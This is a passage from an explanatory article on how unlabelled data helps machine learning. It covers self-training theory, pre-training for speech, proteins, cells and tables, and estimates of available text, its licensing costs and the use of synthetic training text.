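Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, proposed a different way to predict when unlabelled data will help, based on whether the inputs cause the answers or the answers cause the inputs. They assume that the process turning a cause into an effect doesn't depend on how common each cause is. Under this assumption, if the inputs cause the answers, more inputs reveal nothing about the process that the model has to learn. Unlabelled data can help when the answers cause the inputs, because the inputs then carry information about the answers.

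The two bird tasks differ in this way. A bird's species affects the length of its wings, so the wing lengths form a hump for each species. In the ring task, size determines whether the ring fits, and the distribution of sizes doesn't show where the ring's maker set the limit. Many standard tasks are like the species task. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwriting, where the intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7.

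They checked the prediction against published experiments, sorting the datasets by causal direction themselves. In seven of the 31 prediction tasks in one collection, they judged that the answer caused some of the inputs, and unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven (p = 0.0156). That is the lowest p-value the test can produce with seven datasets, but the sample is small. In nine other tasks the inputs caused the answer, and unlabelled data usually helped little (p = 0.6523). The evidence from classification is weaker, since only three of 26 datasets in one comparison and one of eight in another had inputs that caused the answer.

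*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) supports the idea, reporting similar results for language processing. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) claims only that learning from unlabelled effects is possible in principle, so the causal direction doesn't guarantee a gain. Real tasks also mix causes and effects. A doctor's records might include both smoking, which causes a disease, and a cough, which the disease causes.

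Unlabelled inputs may sometimes help even when the input causes the output. Self-training on extra English text raised scores for translation into Nepali. This is unexpected when the Nepali was translated from the English, because the English is then the cause and extra English text should be useless. The added noise may have helped by bringing in outside knowledge, as in consistency training.

### How can a student correct its teacher?

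Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that self-training can correct a teacher's mistakes under two conditions, even though a student trained on the teacher's guesses might be expected to inherit them.

Two examples are neighbours if altering each one slightly, such as by cropping, could produce the same picture. The first condition, expansion, is that any small group of examples within a class has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the group. The second, separation, is that an allowed alteration rarely changes the correct label. Suppose the teacher mislabels a few pictures of frogs. Expansion means those pictures have many correctly labelled neighbours. A student that must give neighbours the same label can't copy both the wrong labels and the right ones, and matching the larger group gives it a lower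 training loss.

The theorem covers a student that strikes the best possible balance between matching the teacher's labels and agreeing across altered copies:

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

Here μ is the share of examples whose true answer can change under an allowed alteration. The theorem assumes that c is above 3 and that the teacher is wrong about fewer than a third of the examples in every class. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, c is 6 and μ is 0.1%, the student's error is at most 4% + 0.24% = 4.24%.

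The formula also fits two of UDA's results. Stronger alterations give each picture more neighbours and so increase c, which may be why RandAugment worked so much better than cropping on CIFAR-10. But μ rises if paraphrases change the true answer, which may be why UDA hardly helped with star ratings. If μ is 3%, the limit in the example becomes 11.2%, which is higher than the teacher's error.

Expansion is a condition on every picture that could exist, not on the pictures in a training set, which are all far apart. Wei and colleagues therefore don't need enough examples to fill the gaps, because they rely on the network to generalise between them. A condition on all possible pictures is hard to check with real photographs, so they used BigGAN, an image generator that can produce as many pictures as needed.

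Researchers trained a classifier to sort generated pictures into ten groups, such as dogs, cars and fungi. It misclassified 6.3% of them. The researchers then searched for small changes to other pictures that would produce one the classifier got wrong. They succeeded for 20% of those pictures, with changes averaging 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The set of mistakes therefore had a neighbourhood about three times its size. Self-training raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.7%, and it corrected mistakes more often when they were close to a correctly classified picture, as the theory predicts. However, the theory's condition applies to every small set, and this test checked only one set of mistakes. Generated pictures may also blend into one another more smoothly than real ones.

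An experiment with real images tests the method more directly. The classifier learned from labelled images of plain handwritten digits, then had to read digits on coloured, patterned backgrounds. It scored 57.3% with no further training and 60.7% after training on its own pseudo-labels. When it was also trained to give the same answer after small changes to each picture, it scored 79.8%.

### Why does predicting a hidden part help?

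Contrastive learning, which trains a model to match two altered views of the same picture, has a similar explanation. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) imagined a network of all possible altered pictures, with a link between any two that could come from the same original. Two pictures of French bulldogs may look very different, but a chain of intermediate pictures connects them, while links between pictures of dogs and cats are rare. HaoChen and colleagues showed that a version of contrastive training amounts to spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing such a network where its links are sparsest.

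If the links follow the categories, a linear probe is guaranteed to have a small error, and the number of labels it needs grows only in proportion to the number of clusters. One category may contain several clusters, such as breeds of dog. The paper's version of the loss matched or beat several established methods on standard image tests, but this supports the method more than the assumption about links.

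Predicting a hidden part of the input works differently. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, consider guessing the colours of a black-and-white landscape. Say that forests have an average greenness of 0.8 and deserts 0.2, and that the category is the only thing connecting the colours to the rest of the picture. If p is the probability that a picture shows a forest, the best guess for its greenness is

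0.8 · p + 0.2 · (1 − p)

A network that predicts 0.65 has in effect inferred that p is 0.75 without being given any information about forests. A linear classifier can learn to identify the category from that prediction with few labels. The error due to having few labels shrinks roughly as k/n, where k is the number of categories and n is the number of labels.

Lee and colleagues call exact independence of this kind "a strong assumption that is rarely satisfied in practice". The colours of a real forest, for example, also depend on the season and the light. The paper's main theorem allows for such factors and for approximate independence, but its guarantee weakens as the data departs further from exact independence.

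For next-word prediction, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, point out that many classification tasks are sentence completions in disguise. A model that knows what people write after a film review must know that a smiley is more likely after a good one. Adding "This movie is" to the review makes the clue stronger, much like the "very" that Radford and colleagues added for GPT-1. They prove that

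classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

The term τ is the loss that would remain if the model's next-word probabilities were perfect. B limits the classifier's weights, ε is how far the language model is from perfect prediction, and γ reflects how well its training text covers texts like the reviews. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value halves the second term, so better word prediction brings better classification, but with diminishing returns.

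Saunshi and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews with a small GPT-2. A classifier that used only the probabilities of about 30 relevant next words labelled 82.6% of reviews correctly, or 85.4% with the added phrase. Using the model's full output of 768 numbers raised accuracy to 87.5%, and fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 91.4%. Most of what the classifier needed was therefore in the next-word probabilities, which supports the theory well. The researchers acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why the full output did better.

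More recent theory deals with how much unlabelled data is enough and which methods can use it. *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2026) analyses pre-training followed by a linear model. As the unlabelled data grows relative to the labelled data, the part of the error due to imperfect pre-training disappears. The remaining error is the ordinary error of fitting a linear model to limited labels, and only more labels can reduce it.

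The choice of method can matter as much as the amount of data. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes a toy problem with 15 labelled points, in which adding unlabelled points did not help kernel principal component analysis, an older way to find the main directions of variation in data. A self-supervised method that compares altered copies of the data kept improving as points were added. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) proves a similar gap between ordinary principal component analysis and a simple masked autoencoder.

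### Speech and proteins

These theories suggest that the methods should also work on other kinds of data whose inputs contain strong evidence of the answers. Speech is a good candidate, since the words a person intends to say cause the sound. The standard test is LibriSpeech, 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks split into a "clean" part and a harder "other" part. It measures the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the transcript.

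Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 adapts masked prediction to sound. In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Baevski, Zhou and colleagues hid about half of each recording in short stretches, and trained the network to pick the right sound for each hidden moment from among 100 wrong ones from the same recording. They pre-trained on 53,000 hours of audiobooks without transcripts and then fine-tuned on different amounts of LibriSpeech:

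| Transcribed speech | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, other |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| 1 hour | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 960 hours | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 960 hours, without pre-training | 2.1% | 4.6% |

A network pre-trained on unlabelled recordings and then trained on 100 hours of transcribed speech did slightly better than the same network trained on 960 hours without pre-training, so the unlabelled recordings replaced about nine tenths of the labels. The better-known result, which used only ten minutes of transcribed speech, also depended on unlabelled text. The system used a separate language model, trained on the text of books, to choose among possible transcripts, and without it got about 40% of the words wrong.

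Google's *Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied Noisy Student to the same test. With all the labels and about 60,000 hours of unlabelled speech, it reached error rates of 1.7% and 3.4%, practically the same as wav2vec 2.0. With 100 transcribed hours and the other 860 hours of LibriSpeech as unlabelled data, its error rates were 4.2% and 8.6%, compared with 2.3% and 5.0% for wav2vec 2.0. The networks differed, but pre-training seems to have worked better than self-training when transcripts were scarce. Google then combined the two methods in *Pushing the Limits of Semi-Supervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) and set a record of 1.4% and 2.6%.

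Audiobooks turned out to be a narrow test of speech recognition. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) learned from 680,000 hours of web recordings with transcripts of uneven quality, a form of weak supervision. Whisper and a version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on LibriSpeech both had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean audiobooks, but on other English recordings wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Much of that gap probably comes from fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 only on labelled audiobooks, rather than from its pre-training.

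Proteins are long chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters, and databases contain many more sequences than measurements of what each protein does. Evolution links a protein's sequence to its function. If a change at some position would stop a protein from working, organisms with that change tend to die out, so the position stays nearly the same across related species. A model that learns to predict hidden letters in these sequences can therefore learn something about function.

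Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE*, trained the same Transformer with and without pre-training on 31 million sequences:

| Task | Labels only | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of altered fluorescent proteins (correlation) | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Stability of a protein (correlation) | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Recognising distantly related proteins (accuracy) | 9% | 21% |
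| Local shape at each position (accuracy) | 70% | 73% |

The gains on the first two tasks are very large, although a score near zero suggests that the Transformer was a poor choice without pre-training. An older technique reached 80% on local shape. It searches the databases for a protein's relatives and lines up their sequences, so it also relies on unlabelled data, in a form designed by biologists.

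AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, combined this technique with both families of methods in 2021. It was trained to restore hidden letters in the aligned sequences. Its developers also used an early version to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins whose structures nobody had measured, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on those and the measured structures. They reported that this procedure, the same one Noisy Student uses, improved accuracy considerably.

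However, more pre-training doesn't always help. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (2024), Li, Amini and colleagues ran 370 experiments with protein language models. Pre-training helped on almost every task, but on most of them, larger models and longer pre-training did not improve results further. Those tasks seemed to need only simple features that the models had learned early in pre-training.

### Single cells and DNA

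Biologists can measure how active each gene is in a single cell, and public collections contain these measurements for tens of millions of cells. Developers have pre-trained models on this data much as BERT was trained on text, by hiding the activity of some genes and having the model predict it from the others. scGPT, for example, was trained on data from 33 million human cells. One hope was that such models could predict what happens to a cell when a researcher switches a gene on or off, which would make many laboratory experiments unnecessary.

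Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these models and two other neural networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. The data came from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. Every model had a larger error than a simple baseline that adds the two genes' separate effects. For example, if raising one gene's activity increases a third gene's activity by 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, and raising another's increases it by 0.3, the baseline predicts an increase of 0.8 for the pair.

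In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of altering genes that were not altered in their training data. None consistently beat a linear model, or even a prediction that every alteration has the average effect. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then took the vectors that scGPT and another model had learned for each gene and put them into the linear model. The linear model did as well as the full networks or better, but the vectors were only slightly more useful than random ones. Vectors learned from data on altered genes in another type of cell helped much more.

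This last comparison suggests that the models had learned from the wrong kind of data. Observing ordinary cells reveals which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes control which others. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the general point with storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates. A model could predict births from the number of storks, but adding storks would not raise the birth rate.

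Adding more of the same data doesn't seem to solve the problem either. DenAdel and colleagues (2024) pre-trained 375 models on different subsets of a collection of 22.2 million cells, and performance usually stopped improving at a fraction of the full collection.

Some developers of such models dispute how these tests measure success. Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that most genes barely respond to an alteration, so predicting the average looks better than it is. When they gave more weight to the genes that do respond, neural networks beat the average. This is a fair objection to the comparison with the average, but a weaker one to the comparison with the sum of two effects, which makes a specific prediction for each pair. The Arc Institute's State model (2025)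 learns from ordinary cells and from more than 100 million cells that researchers had deliberately altered. Its developers report better results than simple baselines, which fits the finding that the gains come from experimental data.

The results for DNA are mixed. *Genomic Foundationless Models* (2024) compared seven pre-trained DNA models with copies that started from random weights, on 52 tasks. These copies often did as well or better after the same fine-tuning. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that small, carefully tuned supervised networks could match or beat pre-trained models on DNA, satellite pictures and time series. Oliver and colleagues had found that better-tuned baselines removed much of the apparent gain from unlabelled pictures.

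DNA is probably harder to learn from than protein because evolution has preserved less of the sequence. Only about a tenth of the human genome shows clear signs of being preserved, and about half consists of repeated sequences. A model that predicts hidden letters therefore spends most of its training on stretches where the letters reveal little about function.

Developers have had more success predicting which mutations are harmful. The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025 after training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of organisms. It can identify harmful mutations in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1 without fine-tuning. GPN-MSA, a much smaller model, receives the human sequence aligned with those of other vertebrates, so it can compare species directly. Its developers trained it in a few hours and reported that it identified harmful human mutations better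 than larger models given only one genome. As with proteins, the choice and arrangement of the unlabelled data seem to matter more than its quantity.

### Tables

Pre-training came late to tables of numbers and categories, such as patient records or sales figures, though these are probably the most common data in business. The word "river" means much the same in every document, but 37.2 may be a temperature in one table and a price in another, so a model that learns to fill gaps in one table learns little that applies to the next. For years the best methods were collections of decision trees, trained from scratch on each table.

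TabPFN, from the University of Freiburg and the company Prior Labs, beat them without pre-training on any real tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program generated about 130 million artificial datasets. For each one, the program drew a random network of causes and effects, ran numbers through it, and picked one column as the answer. A Transformer received some rows with their answers and learned to predict the answers for the others. Given a real table with some labelled rows, it now fills in the missing labels without further training.

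On tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the best earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. Its average classification score was 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the best decision-tree method with standard settings. These scores exaggerate the difference, because the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, even if their results are close.

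Artificial rows generated by random networks replace real data and expose the model to many possible relations between columns. Each row automatically comes with a correct answer, so this is neither supervised learning in the usual sense nor learning from unlabelled data.

Real tables may still help. *Real-TabPFN* (2025), from the same group, continued TabPFN's training on a small set of large, carefully chosen real datasets, and its predictions improved on 29 test datasets. Broader collections of tables from the web helped less. *TabDPT* (2024) applied self-supervised learning to real tables by picking a column at random and training the model to predict it from the others. In its experiments, adding real data made training faster and improved predictions on new tables.

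## How much unlabelled data is left, and what does it cost?

Selecting data carefully helps with text as well as with tables, as T5's developers found when they pre-trained the same network on six collections.

The C4 collection came from one month of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Filtering kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped pages with any word from a list of obscenities, and deleted repeated passages. This cut 6.1TB of English text to 745GB.

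| Text for pre-training | Size | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, uncleaned | 6.1TB | 81.46 | 78.78 | 68.04 |
| Web pages, cleaned (C4) | 745GB | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| News sites | 35GB | 83.83 | 80.39 | 72.38 |
| Pages that Reddit users recommended | 17GB | 84.03 | 81.42 | 71.40 |
| Wikipedia | 16GB | 81.85 | 81.29 | 68.01 |
| Wikipedia and books | 20GB | 83.65 | 82.08 | 73.24 |

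The uncleaned text did worse than C4 on all seven of T5's benchmarks, including summarisation and translation. But each network trained on only about 34 billion tokens, a small part of either web collection, so the experiment compares the average quality of the text. It can't show what a much longer training run would gain from the extra text.

Some small collections did well because they resembled the tests. Nearly all of the SuperGLUE gain from Wikipedia and books came from one reading task whose largest source is fiction. The share of questions answered perfectly on that task rose from 25.8% to 50.9%. News text raised the score on a task about news articles from 68.2 to 73.7. Wikipedia alone slightly raised the score on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, but lowered the SuperGLUE score by three points.

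### Choosing text takes human judgement

C4 still contained a lot of repetition after cleaning. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues at Google found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in it. Models they trained without such duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often.

The Reddit collection contained only pages that someone had linked to in a post with a score of at least three. One month of Common Crawl yielded just 2GB of such pages, so T5's developers used twelve months. The scores came from users' votes, which worked as cheap quality labels even though nobody had cast them to train a language model.

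Developers now often train a small classifier to recognise good text. For DCLM, an open collection from 2024, the examples of good text included highly rated answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers kept the top-scoring tenth of pages. Developers also filter images. Noisy Student's developers used ImageNet's categories to help select photographs, and DINOv3's developers kept only about a tenth of their pictures.

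### Using the same text again

Strict filtering leaves less text, so a long training run may have to go through it several times. T5's developers tested this by training on ever smaller pieces of C4, always for 2^35 tokens (about 34 billion):

| Different tokens | Times used | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 available | at most once | 83.28 | 71.36 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.87 | 72.03 |
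| 134 million | 256 | 82.62 | 69.97 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.55 | 64.76 |
| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.34 | 59.29 |

Using the text 64 times barely lowered scores, while using it 4,096 times lowered them by 7 points on GLUE and 12 on SuperGLUE. The loss on the training text became very low, which suggests that the network had memorised it. Without pre-training, the same network scored only 66.22 on GLUE and 53.04 on SuperGLUE, so eight million tokens, roughly the length of eighty novels, gave more than half of the benefit of pre-training on GLUE and a third of it on SuperGLUE. T5 hides different words on each pass, which probably made repetition less harmful.

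For models that predict the next word, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated what repeated text is worth from more than 400 training runs. They fitted this formula:

effective tokens = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant of about 15. With 100 billion different tokens, four passes are worth 372 billion fresh tokens, close to the 400 billion that the model processes. Sixteen passes process 1,600 billion tokens but are worth 1,048 billion fresh ones, and no number of passes can be worth more than 1,600 billion. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that made one pass over 178 billion.

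The formula assumes that extra passes never do harm, but they can. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, a model that had made several passes was worse than one that had stopped after the first. They define the value of a repeated token as

value = (F − U) / (D − U)

where D is the total number of tokens processed and F is the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss in one pass. If four passes over 1 billion tokens do as well as 3.4 billion fresh ones, each repeated token is worth 2.4/3 = 0.8 of a fresh one.

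A second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02, so it was nearly as good as new text. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models trained on 300 per parameter. Chai and Xiong also measured how much higher the loss was than with the same amount of fresh text, in bits per byte:

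extra loss = 0.0203 · (R · N / U)^1.07

If a developer triples the size of a model without adding text, the extra loss grows by a factor of 3.2. When the amount of text was fixed, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when the text grew along with the model. These models are all tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger ones.

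Better training can also get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computing. With standard settings, larger models and more passes over the text eventually made the loss rise. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking a network's weights slightly at every step. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions.

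Five such networks, with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what standard training would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues' headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size.

They also report a ratio of 17.5 for mathematics. They made eight models by further training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the eight models averaged 40.6 on three tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. But that one model used the original settings, and it might also have done better with smaller batches, which alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5.

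### Counting the web

The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. In 2024 they revised the median date for exhausting all usable public text to 2028.

Their method starts from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

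250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each number. Much of this text is poor, and the paper assumes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the total. It then counts the usable part several times, because models can train on the same text repeatedly. For example, keeping a fifth of the total and using it three times gives 306 trillion tokens. The paper's own estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

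The largest known training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate an 80% chance that training sets will become as large as the stock of available text between 2026 and 2032. This would happen sooner if developers trained small models on more text than is efficient, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

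The forecast moved by four years between the two versions because other researchers had found that well-filtered web pages can be better training data than books and articles, and that models can train on the same text more than once. Similar findings could move it again. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, keeps the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and says that developers could use up this text before 2030.

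### How much do current models use?

Few developers of leading models publish the size of their training sets. DeepSeek is an exception. Its two V4 models of April 2026 were trained on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion two years earlier. DeepSeek is well below the trend, since growth by a factor of 2.4 a year would have brought Llama 3's figure to about 86 trillion.

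For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a rough guess is possible from the computing. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations. Villalobos and colleagues use this rule for efficient training:

tokens = √(20/6 · calculations)

At 9 × 10^26 calculations, this method gives about 55 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the estimated stock. The true number could be lower if much of the computing went into reinforcement learning, or higher if OpenAI trained a relatively small model for a long time.

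These numbers don't fit Elon Musk's claim, quoted in OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted". The claim may be closer to the truth for the best text. Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens, and in one experiment they cite, the best results came from keeping only the top tenth. Adding the rest seemed no better than repeating that tenth. A tenth of 130 trillion is 13 trillion, so training a model on 33 trillion tokens must already involve repeating text, using weaker pages or drawing on other sources.

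Most languages have far less unlabelled text than English. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one large web collection leaves about 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. By their formula, repeating those tokens endlessly would help a model no more than training once on 1.6 billion different tokens.

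People may also be writing less of the most useful text. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, new questions fell from over 200,000 a month to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%.

### Pictures, video and private messages

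To compare pictures with text, Villalobos and colleagues count each image, and each second of video, as about 30 tokens:

| Source | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 |
| Pages in Google's index | 510 |
| Text on the whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

That makes about 10 trillion images and 1.4 million years of video, so vision training is in no danger of running out of data. DINOv3's 1.7 billion images are less than 0.02% of the image total.

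It is much less clear how far pictures can replace text in training a language model. Villalobos and colleagues thought there were too few pictures to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* suggests that images, video and audio could triple the available data, and *AI in 2030* suggests they could multiply it by ten or more. The estimates depend mainly on how many tokens each picture is counted as. They don't measure how much a language model learns from a second of video, which matters more.

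Social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of text that search engines can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets grow so fast. They doubt that developers will use it, since doing so would seriously breach people's privacy and competing companies hold the data.

### What free text costs

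Common Crawl charges nothing for its archive, and for years developers also collected text from most websites without paying. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues tracked the sites behind C4. Within about a year, robots.txt files had restricted at least 5% of C4's tokens, and at least 28% of those from its most important and best-maintained sources. If terms of service are included, 45% of C4 was restricted. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and letting sites charge for access.

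Some owners sell access instead. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. Reddit's posts and votes had previously been used for free to sort web pages. News Corp's licence to OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. DeepSeek says in its V4 model card that it pre-trains on licensed as well as public data.

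American courts have been fairly lenient about training itself and stricter about how companies get their copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour, largely because the writers who sued had offered little evidence of lost sales, but he warned that such training would often be illegal. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 over song lyrics that its models had memorised.

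Computing costs far less per book. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its 2024 model V3 at $5.6 million for 14.8 trillion tokens, or 38 cents per million tokens. At that rate, one pass over a 100,000-word book would cost about five cents. The $3,000 was compensation for piracy, not a market price, but it suggests that training costs would rise sharply if developers had to pay for every text.

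AI companies don't pay for most of their training data, so computing still dominates their budgets. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The book settlement equals about two weeks of that spending. Villalobos and colleagues expect data to cost more than computing if data becomes the bottleneck.

Paying people to write new text on the same scale would be very expensive. By one calculation, ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

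### Text written by machines

Language models write far faster. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, a rate of 36.5 trillion a year. Back-translation had already shown that machine-made text can be useful for training, but there the network learned to produce human-written sentences from machine-translated ones. A model that pre-trains on synthetic text learns to produce text like the machine's, including its faults.

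Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed the danger of training models on other models' output in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on text from an earlier model, trained the next one on its output, and so on. Rare words and ideas disappeared first, and after several generations the output was nonsense. When they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round, the damage was minor. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that the decline stops if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. Kim and colleagues object that this comparison is uneven because each generation then trains on more text than the last.

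In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens of human text and had it generate text freely. They then trained a new model of the same size on the same human text plus the synthetic text. The second model had a lower loss than the first, about equal to the 3.43 they predicted for an infinitely large single model. The first model was trained only on the human text, so this looks like another way of getting more from the same text. They think the second model in effect combines two networks, the first model and itself.

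Most developers use a model to rewrite existing pages instead. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite C4's pages in styles such as encyclopedia prose or questions and answers. Training on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone. The rewriting model had learned from a much larger collection, so it may have added some information that wasn't in the pages.

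Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared rewriting training text with repeating it while preparing its Kimi K2 model in 2025. A model trained for one pass over each of ten rewritten versions answered 28.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% after ten passes over the original text.

In the broadest test, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models. Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse in many subjects. But with one third rewritten text and two thirds web text, large training runs reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as with web text alone. Using a bigger model to rewrite the text did not reliably help.

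Synthetic data is easiest to trust in mathematics and programming, where a program can check it. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens during reinforcement learning.

Machine-written text also gets into training sets unintentionally, because people publish so much of it. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of V4's web data, so developers are now paying to remove some machine-written text as well as to generate it.
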